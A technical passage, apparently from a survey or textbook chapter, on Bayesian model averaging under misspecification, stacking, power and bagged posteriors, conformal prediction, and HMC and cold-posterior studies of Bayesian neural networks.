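With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true model stays above $\delta w^*$ at all times. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for any single time chosen in advance, and *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as the counterpart of Markov's inequality for all times at once. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice.

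For Alice's loaded die, the probability that her belief in the truth ever falls to 0.001 is at most $0.001/0.1=1\%$. Francetich and Kreps worked with the logarithm of the posterior weight and obtained a bound of $\log(0.1)/\log(0.001)$, or 33%.

This result does not require the labels to be independent or the truth to be drawn from the prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses it to build sets that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, contain the true parameter at all times simultaneously. Each set contains the parameter values whose posterior weight is more than $\delta$ times their prior weight. The paper applies the method to an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the 95% ranges for the two colours no longer overlapped, so an observer could have stopped there and concluded that most of the balls were green. A prior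 that puts almost no weight near the truth makes the sets wider, but they remain valid.

The average is not the only possible numerator for $R_t$. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) presents a version due to Herbert Robbins (1970), in which the probabilities come from any sequence of estimates, as long as each estimate uses only earlier data. The sets are small when these forecasts have a low log loss. Bayesian averaging is a good choice because the log-loss bound limits how badly it can do. The two results fit together, since $\log R_t$ is the total log loss of the true model minus that of the average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times:

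$$L^*_t-\log\frac1\delta\;<\;\bar L_t\;\le\;L^*_t+\log\frac1{w^*}.$$

For $w^*=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the average never gets more than 4.6 ahead of the truth or more than 6.9 behind it.

A lower bound on the true model's weight does not guarantee that the weight will grow. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the weight tends to 1 if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true model has positive prior weight in a countable set of distinct models. Each observation then raises the log odds of the true model against a rival by the KL divergence between them, on average. For Alice's die this is only 0.0038 per throw, so if the die is loaded, she needs about 1,800 throws to raise the weight of the loaded model from 10% to 99%. The paper also gives an example in which the observations are not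 independent draws and the true model's weight does not reliably approach 1.

Their convergence proof does not extend to uncountable sets of models, which include every network with continuous weights. Any single weight setting then has posterior probability zero, so convergence has to mean that the posterior concentrates near the true weights. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this for smooth models with a fixed number of identifiable parameters. Ville's inequality still applies to densities, and it guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior density at the true weights stays above $\delta$ times the prior density there. This is a weak constraint in high dimensions, because the density elsewhere can grow by an enormous factor.

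Even with countably many models, the floor on the true model's weight can be very low. If a million models have equal prior weights and $\delta$ is 0.01, the true model may end up with a weight of only about $10^{-8}$. If only that model predicted harm, the averaged forecast would hardly change. The floor is more useful for examining the plausible models separately and using the most pessimistic forecast among them, as Bengio and colleagues do to bound the probability of harm.

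## What Bayesian model averaging does not guarantee

The results showing that averaged forecasts come close to the true probabilities all assume that the set being averaged contains a true model. With real data, it usually doesn't. Some setting of a network's weights may come close to the process that produced the labels, but few people expect an exact match. Without a true model in the set, the average can behave badly even in a tiny example.

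### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a forecaster considers two models of a coin. In one, heads has probability 0.3, and in the other it has probability 0.7. Each model has prior probability one half, and the coin is in fact fair. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 model by $0.7/0.3$, and every tail divides them by the same number. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the posterior log odds are therefore

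$$\log\frac{w_{0.7}}{w_{0.3}}=(H-T)\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.847\,(H-T).$$

After $n$ tosses, $H-T$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so a difference of 10 is typical after 100 tosses. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the 0.7 model has a posterior probability of 99.98%, and the averaged forecast of heads is almost exactly 0.7. With 45 heads and 55 tails, the forecast is almost exactly 0.3.

More data make this worse. The chance that one of the two models has more than 99.9% of the posterior is about 37% after 100 tosses and about 93% after 10,000. Which model it is depends on luck. A fair coin's counts of heads and tails become equal again infinitely often, so the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other.

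A forecast of 0.7 (or 0.3) for a fair coin has an expected log loss of $-\tfrac12(\log0.7+\log0.3)=0.780$ nats per toss (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Giving the two models fixed weights of one half produces a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. The Bayesian model average is also miscalibrated, since it is 70% confident and right half the time. Splitting its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not reveal the problem, because the epistemic part measures disagreement between the models and is almost zero when one model has nearly all the weight.

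None of this violates the bound on total log loss, which compares the average only with the models on the list. On the 55 heads and 45 tails, the 0.7 model has a total loss of 73.80 and the average has a loss of 74.49. The gap is 0.69, just within the $\log 2$ that the bound allows. Always forecasting 0.5, which no model on the list does, would have had a loss of 69.31. The bound still holds after 10,000 tosses with a typical difference of 100 between heads and tails, even though the average's total loss is then about 830 nats higher than the constant forecast's.

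### Selecting a model and combining models

The posterior weighs the hypothesis that the 0.3 model produced all of the tosses against the hypothesis that the 0.7 model produced all of them. The equal mixture, in which either model might produce each toss, is a third hypothesis, and the posterior gives it no weight because the prior gave it none. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) therefore describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection". The weights are spread out only while there are too few data to tell the models apart.

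Minka was responding to experiments by Pedro Domingos in which Bayesian averaging did worst among several ways of combining classifiers. Minka's counterexample has three overlapping circles in the plane, each serving as one classifier. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, so a majority vote is always right. As the training set grows, the Bayesian average shifts its weight towards whichever circle makes the fewest errors, and its accuracy falls. If two classifiers have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, he notes, the average will eventually put all its weight on the second.

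Statisticians call the situation M-closed when the true model is on the list. They call it M-open when the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, recommend replacing posterior weights in the M-open case with weights chosen for their predictions. Their method, stacking, picks non-negative weights that add up to 1 and maximise

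$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to case $i$ after fitting all the other cases. Leaving out case $i$ stops a model from gaining weight by memorising it. Refitting every model $n$ times would take too long, so they fit once and reweight the posterior samples, giving more weight to samples that predicted case $i$ poorly.

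The two coin models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their predictions. With 55 heads and 45 tails, stacking gives the 0.7 model a weight of 0.625 and forecasts heads with probability 0.55. As the tosses accumulate, the weight tends to one half and the forecast to 0.5. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) write in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that a posterior weight is the probability that model $k$ generated the data set, while a stacking weight estimates the probability that the next data point comes from model $k$. They also report that posterior weights can concentrate on a different model when new data are drawn from the same source, as happens with the coin, and that even equal weights sometimes predict better.

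Stacking can only produce forecasts that lie between those of the models. If the coin had a bias of 0.9, the best combination would be the 0.7 model alone, and stacking would do no better than the posterior. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) makes the same point about truths that arise in other ways, such as from a sum of independent quantities that the models describe separately. Yao and colleagues also found that the weights can be unstable when there are few data relative to the effective number of parameters. With large samples and under mild conditions, stacking finds the best weighted combination even if no model is true.

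When each model has its own parameters, posterior weights can also depend heavily on prior choices that barely affect each model's own predictions. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1 and whose prior is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the model's own predictions, because the prior was already flat over that range. But it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100, because the wider prior puts less of its mass on parameter values that fit the data.

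Gelman (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, a blog post named after the paper he co-wrote, says flatly that traditional model averaging doesn't work, but quotes three discussants who insist that Bayesian thinking is not at fault. Minka's remedy supports them. It puts a prior on the mixing weights and computes a posterior over combinations, which for the coin would concentrate on the equal mixture. The log-loss bound then compares the forecaster with every combination too. Yao and colleagues agree that enlarging the model this way would be ideal, but recommend stacking because the enlargement takes so much work.

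### Why the posterior undervalues disagreement

A neural network has a continuum of models instead of two, so the nearest one may be very good. The same tendency exists, however. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces it to an inequality. Let $\rho$ be any distribution over the weights, and let $L(\theta)$ be the expected log loss of the single model $\theta$ on new data. Since minus the logarithm is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

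$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{loss of the averaged forecast}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(\theta)]}_{\text{average loss of the members}}.$$

We want a $\rho$ that makes the left side small, but the Bayesian posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes upper bound on the right side. With high probability over the draw of the training set, this bound holds for every $\rho$ simultaneously. Apart from terms that do not depend on $\rho$, it is the free energy divided by $n$. As $n$ grows, the prior matters less and the posterior tends towards the minimiser of the right side. That minimiser puts all the weight on the member with the lowest loss, because an average of the members' losses is never lower than the lowest of them.

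Masegosa proves that this is harmless only if no average predicts better than the best single model. This condition holds when the model is right. It can also hold when the model is wrong, as with the coin of bias 0.9, so misspecification alone does not make the posterior a poor choice. The posterior is a poor choice when averaging would cancel the models' errors.

A tighter inequality keeps track of how much the members disagree:

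$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}\,p(y\mid x,\theta)}{2\max_\theta p(y\mid x,\theta)^2}\right].$$

For the fair coin, both models have an expected loss of 0.780, so the first term on the right is 0.780 whatever the weights are. The posterior's objective therefore does not favor an equal mixture over a single model, but the variance term does. If the 0.7 model has weight $w$, the variance of the forecast is $0.16\,w(1-w)$, which is largest at $w=\tfrac12$. At that weight, the bound is 0.740 and the true loss of the mixture is 0.693.

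Masegosa turns the tighter inequality into training objectives that reward disagreement between members. In one illustration, a linear regression model has a noise variance set lower than that of the data. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the best line, so its predictions have too little spread. With the new objective, the intercept stays uncertain, and its variation compensates for the missing noise. The predictions improve, but the spread of the intercept no longer indicates how well the data determine it. Anyone who reads that spread as epistemic uncertainty will wrongly conclude that more data would help.

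The argument describes the limit of large samples. A network with many more weights than training examples may be far from that limit, and its posterior may still cover many different functions.

### Credible sets that miss too often

Misspecification also affects statements about the parameters. A 95% credible set has posterior probability 0.95. When the model is right and there are plenty of data, its coverage, the fraction of repeated samples in which it contains the true parameter, is also about 95%. When the model is wrong, there is no true parameter, and the natural target is $\theta_*$, the value whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) explains why credible sets then have the wrong coverage for $\theta_*$.

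Two matrices matter. $\mathcal H$ is the average curvature of the log loss at $\theta_*$, and $\mathcal I$ measures how much the gradient of the log loss varies from sample to sample. In large samples of size $n$, the covariance of the posterior and the actual sampling covariance of the estimate are

$$\text{posterior: }\ \frac1n\mathcal H^{-1},\qquad\qquad \text{estimate: }\ \frac1n\mathcal H^{-1}\mathcal I\,\mathcal H^{-1}.$$

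Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. If the model is right, $\mathcal H=\mathcal I$ and the two expressions are equal. Otherwise the posterior can be too narrow or too wide.

Suppose a model assumes that measurements are Gaussian with an unknown mean and variance 1, but their real variance is 4. Then $\mathcal H=1$ and $\mathcal I=4$. The posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, while the sample mean has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$. The 95% credible interval therefore contains the true mean only 67% of the time, however large $n$ is. The same ratio arises if every patient in a data set contributes four nearly identical scans and the model treats the scans as independent. The posterior is then about as narrow as it should be with four times as many patients.

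Some statisticians hoped to avoid these problems by doing without the prior and likelihood. In predictive Bayesian inference, one specifies only a rule for predicting the next observation from the earlier ones. One then uses this rule to simulate a long continuation of the data, calculates the quantity of interest from the real and simulated data together, and repeats this many times. The distribution of the results serves as the posterior. The method needs no Markov chain sampling, and people have already applied it to neural networks for tabular data.

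Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that these posteriors concentrate, or narrow around a single value, as data accumulate. But both that value and the posterior's width depend on the prediction rule. They find that the coverage of a credible set can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the problem. They conclude that the prediction rule must, in a precise sense, contain the true process for inferences to be calibrated in general.

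*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) separates the requirements for a posterior's location and its width. The posterior concentrates on the right value if the prediction rule gets the quantity of interest right in the limit, even if the rule is wrong about everything else. For the width to be right, the variability that the rule simulates must also match the sampling variability of the estimate. A rule that simulates Gaussian measurements with variance 1 when the real variance is 4 meets only the first requirement. Its posterior for the mean concentrates on the right value, but its 95% interval again covers that value only 67% of the time. In one of the paper's regression examples with a misspecified rule, the nominal 95% set had 78.5% coverage. A posterior that narrows steadily as data arrive is therefore poor evidence that its stated uncertainty is right.

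### Sequences that defeat every forecaster

By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster is calibrated with probability one under its own distribution. Oakes showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives the sequence explicitly: it rains only on the days when the forecast probability of rain is below one half, and on all of them. Either those days or the remaining days must occur infinitely often, and on whichever days do, the frequency of rain differs from the average forecast by at least one half.

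Such a sequence can look ordinary. A forecaster with a uniform prior on a coin's bias assigns probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses. The first forecast is 0.5, so the toss lands tails. The next forecast is $1/3$, so the toss lands heads, which brings the forecast back to 0.5. Oakes's sequence for this forecaster is tails, heads, repeating forever. The forecasts approach 0.5 and half the tosses land heads, so a single wide bin around 0.5 would show no error. If we split the tosses by whether the forecast was below 0.5, the forecasts are off by about one half in each group.

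The construction requires a deterministic forecaster and outcomes that respond to the forecasts, as when spammers test their messages against a filter. V'yugin describes how Foster and Vohra avoided it in 1998 by choosing each forecast partly at random. The adversary may know the probabilities of the possible forecasts but must fix the outcome before seeing which one is drawn, and the forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence with probability 1. V'yugin proves that full calibration requires increasingly fine gradations between forecasts. If the forecasts always stay at least $\Delta$ apart, some sequence keeps producing an average error of at least $\Delta/4$ on the high or the low forecasts. For forecasts in whole percentages, this bound is 0.0025, which hardly matters in practice.

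Belot used topology to describe how common the bad sequences are. A set of sequences is meagre, or topologically negligible, if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Equivalently, suppose two players take turns adding finite strings of 0s and 1s to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always force the infinite result to fall outside it. Against any given forecaster, the second player can follow Oakes's rule on each turn until the average error on the high or the low forecasts reaches one quarter, which will happen after enough days whatever came before. Because this happens on every turn, the two average errors cannot both converge to zero. The set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre, so failure is typical in the topological sense.

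A set of sequences can be typical in this sense and still have probability zero. In the same game, the second player could add heads on every turn until three quarters of all tosses so far were heads. So the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to one half are meagre too, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Dawid had already replied to a related result that the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails have probability zero under every computable Bayesian forecaster. Belot's worry is about rationality, since coherence obliges people to be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities they consider. He accepts that this poses no special problem for a working statistician. Misspecification is a more pressing concern for someone training a network on data that do not change in response to its predictions.

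### How averaging changes confidence

The drop in confidence that averaging can cause does not depend on whether the weights come from a posterior. If member $s$ has weight $w_s$ and gives class $k$ the probability $p_{sk}$, then

$$\max_k\sum_s w_s\,p_{sk}\;\le\;\sum_s w_s\max_k p_{sk},$$

because each member gives the class that the average favours at most the probability it gives its own favourite. Mean top-class confidence over a test set therefore never rises. Whether that helps depends on how confident the members were to begin with.

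Suppose two classes are equally common, and two members each see an independent clue that points to the right class 80% of the time. Each member assigns a probability of 0.8 to the class its clue points to, so each is calibrated. The clues agree in 68% of cases, where the average is 0.8 but the shared answer is right 94% of the time. In the other 32%, the average is 0.5 for each class, which matches the true probability. Overall, mean confidence is 0.704 and accuracy is 0.8 (with ties broken at random). The average is therefore underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.096, even though both members are calibrated.

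If each member is overconfident and predicts 0.95 instead of 0.8, the average is 0.95 when the clues agree, very close to the true 0.94, and again 0.5 when they disagree. The average has a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.15 for each member. The error is this small only because 0.95 happens to be close to the correct probability when two independent clues agree.

Averaging can worsen calibration, but by Jensen's inequality, the average never has a higher log loss than its members have on average. In the example with calibrated members, the loss drops from 0.500 for each member to 0.429 for the average, even though the average is less well calibrated. Recalibrating the average on held-out data would lower the loss further, to 0.374. It therefore makes sense to fit a temperature to the averaged forecast. Fitting one to each member before averaging tends to produce an underconfident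 forecast.

This is consistent with the theorem that exact averaging is calibrated when the prior and model are right, because individual draws from such a posterior must be overconfident, and averaging lowers their confidence to the right level. In the bag of coins with evenly spread biases, suppose we draw a bias from the posterior for each coin that has shown three heads. The drawn models have a mean confidence of 0.81 in the side they favour, but are right 76% of the time. The averaged forecast gives heads a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The calibration of a single sampled network is therefore a poor guide to the calibration of the average.

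### Power posteriors

Several repairs leave the model as it is and change what one does with it. The mildest is to trust the data less. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ before combining it with the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta).$$

With $\eta$ below 1, each observation counts as a fraction of one, and the posterior is wider. For the Gaussian measurements with real variance 4, setting $\eta=1/4$ gives the posterior exactly the right width. With more than one parameter, $\eta$ rescales the whole covariance matrix by a single factor, which generally cannot make it equal to the sandwich covariance.

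One also has to choose $\eta$. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, review several ways of doing so, including minimising the log loss on each observation in turn and matching the expected gain in information. They conclude that only one reliably gives satisfactory credible sets. This method resamples the data many times, estimates the coverage at different values of $\eta$, and adjusts $\eta$ until the coverage is close to the target level. Studies of neural networks often find better predictions with $\eta$ above 1 ("cold" posteriors), which suggests that the posterior's width is not the only problem in those models.

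Wu and Martin also explain why a power posterior cannot calibrate predictions when there are plenty of data. For any fixed $\eta$, the posterior still concentrates on $\theta_*$, and the predictions become those of a single wrong model. In the two-coin example with 55 heads, $\eta=0.1$ cuts the weight of the 0.7 model to 70% and moves the forecast to 0.58. With the same $\eta$, after 10,000 tosses with 100 more heads than tails, the weight of the 0.7 model is back up to 99.98%.

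The proposed method applies the power to the model's predictions and keeps the ordinary posterior. The new predictive distribution is proportional to $\int p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$, and a resampling algorithm tunes $\eta$ until a chosen quantile has the right coverage. The method is designed for continuous outcomes such as insurance losses, where a model may understate the chance of extreme values. For a classifier whose posterior has concentrated, raising the class probabilities to the power $\eta$ and renormalising is the same as temperature scaling with $T=1/\eta$, so it has the same limitation with unfamiliar inputs.

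Frazier and colleagues avoid choosing a power by replacing the log likelihood with a quadratic form in its gradient, $-\tfrac{1}{2n}\,m_n(\theta)^\top W_n(\theta)^{-1}m_n(\theta)$, where $m_n$ is the gradient over the whole data set and $W_n$ estimates its variance per observation. The resulting posterior has the sandwich covariance in large samples, for any number of parameters, and needs no second derivatives. For the Gaussian measurements, $W_n$ is about 4 and the posterior variance becomes $4/n$, the correct value. But an estimate of $W_n$ built from $n$ separate gradients has rank at most $n$, so it is not invertible for a network with more random weights than training examples. A partially Bayesian network with a thousand random weights would avoid this rank limit if it had at least a thousand training examples. The guarantee applies to credible sets for $\theta_*$, and a model with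 parameters $\theta_*$ may still predict badly.

### Bagged posteriors

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, estimates variability from the data. One draws $n$ cases with replacement from the training set, computes the posterior from them, repeats this many times, and pools the posteriors. Wang and colleagues credit this bagged posterior to Huggins and Miller (2024). Its variance is the ordinary posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean across resamples, and for large samples the latter is the sandwich term.

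For the Gaussian measurements, the total variance is $1/n+4/n=5/n$, while the true sampling variance is $4/n$, so a 95% interval covers the mean about 97% of the time. If the real variance were 1, as the model assumes, the total would be $2/n$ and the coverage over 99%. Bagging therefore tends to make intervals too wide, especially when the model is correct.

Bagging also makes the choice between models more stable. With 55 heads and 45 tails, many resamples contain more tails than heads, so the pooled weight of the 0.7 model drops from 99.98% to about 84%, and the forecast becomes 0.63. Over repeated large data sets, the pooled weight is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 instead of concentrating near 0 and 1. The expected loss is then about 0.72 per toss, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary average and 0.69 for the equal mixture. Stacking does better here because it optimizes the combination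 of models, whereas bagging only represents uncertainty about which model to select.

Ordinary resampling assumes independent cases. If each patient contributes four identical scans and one resamples single scans, a 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time, so one has to resample whole patients instead. Resampling can also require a lot of computation, since every resample needs its own posterior. The method of Wang and colleagues avoids this for predictive Bayesian inference, which already simulates many continuations of the data. Each continuation can start from a different resample without extra simulations. They prove that the resulting credible sets are conservative in large samples.

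### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for new labels even if the model is wrong, but it returns a set of labels instead of a probability. *CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) combines it with Bayesian averaging. To decide whether a label $y$ belongs in the set for a new input, one adds the input with that label to the $n$ training cases and scores all $n+1$ cases by the probability or density that the posterior predictive distribution gives each label. One keeps $y$ if the fraction of scores no higher than the new case's score exceeds $\alpha$.

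The only assumption is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The true label's score is then equally likely to have any rank. With 99 training cases, no ties and $\alpha=0.05$, the procedure leaves out the true label only if its score is among the lowest five of 100, so the set contains it with probability 0.95. A bad model gives large sets but does not reduce coverage below $1-\alpha$. For the fair coin and its two wrong models, the 95% set contains both heads and tails.

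Bhagwat and colleagues note that building a prediction set for each model and taking a majority vote guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ coverage. They average the models' scores instead, with weights that depend on the new case as well as the old ones. The averaged score equals the posterior predictive density given all $n+1$ cases, so it treats them symmetrically and preserves the guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage. If the true model is among the candidates, the sets also become as small as possible as the sample grows. Otherwise, they keep their coverage but may be larger than necessary.

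The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases. If 90% of patients have a common condition and their sets cover 96.7% of the time, overall coverage will still be 95% even if the sets for the remaining 10% cover only 80% of the time. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which fails when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ systematically from the old ones. Coverage can then fall below the stated level without any sign of it in the sets.

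## Approximate inference over all the weights of a network

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network of practical size, but researchers have used a great deal of computation to approximate it closely, partly to find out how a properly Bayesian network behaves. Their results also matter for partially Bayesian networks, because if the full Bayesian average predicts badly, there is little to gain from approximating it with a partial one.

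### A reference from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks that people used in practice at the time. Their main test was a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

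Each HMC sample took 70,248 steps through weight space and occupied 512 of Google's TPU chips for about an hour. The experiment used three chains, or independent runs from different starting weights. Discarding the first 50 samples of each chain and keeping the next 240 gave 720 networks to average. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for a single ordinary network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50.

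They compared it with several methods that need less computation, including stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights it visits are approximate posterior samples. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The distance column is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over clean test images. In the HMC row, the two comparison columns measure one chain against the average of the other two.

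| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on clean images. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be labelled as positive or negative. HMC was also slightly better than the deep ensemble at using low confidence to detect unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.857 against the ensemble's 0.853 when those images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.881 against 0.853 when they were photographs of house numbers.

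The single network had the worst ECE, and all the averaging methods had similar, lower values. Getting closer to the exact average improved accuracy and NLL but not ECE. On CIFAR-10, every averaging method, including HMC, was somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated there, even though mean-field inference was further from HMC's probabilities than any other averaging method in the table.

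The individual HMC samples were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the true class varied between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next, while the average stayed reasonable. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours very confident networks and that the training data do not offset this effect. But the choice of prior made little difference to the average. On the film reviews, three families of prior gave ECEs between 0.024 and 0.029.

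### Did the chains converge?

No test can prove that an HMC run has been long enough to sample from the true posterior. The usual diagnostic, $\hat R$, compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains cover the same range of values. Izmailov and colleagues found $\hat R$ below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some weights $\hat R$ was very large, so the chains were clearly in different parts of weight space. But different weights can compute the same function, and they found no evidence on the ordinary test sets that the predictions had failed to converge.

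Sharma and colleagues later reanalysed the published samples and included corrupted images. They averaged the predictions within each of the three chains and counted the images for which all three chains predicted the same class. This was about 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, but less than 60% of the images under some corruptions.

Some disagreement between chains is inevitable with a finite number of samples, especially on corrupted images, where two classes may be almost tied. To measure how much, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images for every data set, including the corrupted ones, so near-ties alone cannot explain the disagreement between the real chains. They concluded that each chain had explored only part of the posterior's range of predictions, and that more chains would probably find more of it.

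Resampling treats the 240 samples as independent. If successive samples are correlated, a resampled chain will vary less than a fresh chain of the same length would, so part of the gap may arise because the chains were too short. Either way, the chains are not enough to determine the exact average on corrupted images. The HMC results are a fairly good guide to the true posterior on clean images, but nobody has a reliable reference for unfamiliar inputs, where people most want epistemic uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues argue that Bayesian principles alone therefore cannot justify making every weight random, at least with current inference methods.

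### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the full posterior predicts badly. They sampled from

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\bigl(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\bigr)^{1/T},$$

where $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior and a smaller $T$ gives a sharper, or "cold", one. Setting $T=0.1$ amounts to including every training example ten times and cutting the variance of a Gaussian prior to a tenth. As $T$ approaches zero, only the MAP solutions remain. This temperature changes the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling changes the logits of a finished network.

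For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average at $T=1$ was worse than a single ordinary network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and NLL substantially, and also improved the Brier score and the ECE. Even $T=10^{-4}$ was better than $T=1$. A network for the film reviews did best with $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had sharpened their posteriors, in one case through a programming mistake. They questioned the use of approximating the exact posterior more accurately if it really predicts this badly.

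Inaccurate sampling could have caused the effect. Their sampler estimated gradients from small batches of data and omitted the accept-or-reject step that makes HMC exact. On artificial data generated from the prior, for which $T=1$ has to be best on average, both their sampler and HMC did best at $T=1$. On the real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. Izmailov and colleagues were less convinced that the sampler was accurate, because such samplers tend to spread too widely and depend heavily on their settings. When they ran the published code on the film reviews with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with 81% in the original paper. With HMC, $T=1$ had the best accuracy and NLL of all the temperatures they tried on that task, though slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE.

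On CIFAR-10 they could reproduce the effect and traced it to data augmentation. With augmentation, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the accuracy of the original network from 87.5% to 91.1% and cut the NLL from 0.376 to 0.282. Without augmentation, the same change lowered the accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2% and raised the NLL from 0.401 to 0.479. A plausible reason is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each image while the likelihood still counts the image once. The posterior is then wider than the data justify, and a lower temperature compensates. Augmentation with a cold posterior gave the best accuracy of the four combinations, which is a reason to keep both if only good predictions matter.

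Laurence Aitchison proposed a similar explanation based on how people curate the labels. Suppose a data set contains only images on which three independent annotators agreed. If each annotator chooses a label with probability $p$, all three choose it with probability $p^3$, whose logarithm is three times $\log p$. Each agreed label should then count three times, but the usual likelihood counts it once. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this kind of curation explains only part of the effect.

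Wenzel and colleagues themselves suspected that the prior was at fault. They drew networks from a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and found that a typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes whatever image it received, which does not match anyone's beliefs about photographs. Changing the variance did not fix the problem, and larger networks needed colder posteriors. A bad prior should do more harm when there is less training data, but the evidence for this was mixed. As they reduced the data, the Bayesian average deteriorated quickly on the film reviews but held up better than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10.

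They thought the likelihood a less probable cause, since the same likelihood works well in ordinary training. But augmentation, dropout and batch normalisation all depart from a proper likelihood, so they also tried a modified image network without them. They report that the effect remained but call the experiment slightly inconclusive. Their film-review network had a proper likelihood from the start. Izmailov and colleagues instead read the results for the modified image network as showing that $T=1$ was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 once augmentation was off and batch normalisation had been replaced.

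More than one of these explanations can be true. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of curation, augmentation and a poor prior on its own. Curation and augmentation both make the likelihood underweight the evidence, and a poor prior gives weight to implausible functions. All three are problems with the model that defines the posterior, so a more accurate sampler would not fix them.

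### Inputs that never vary in training

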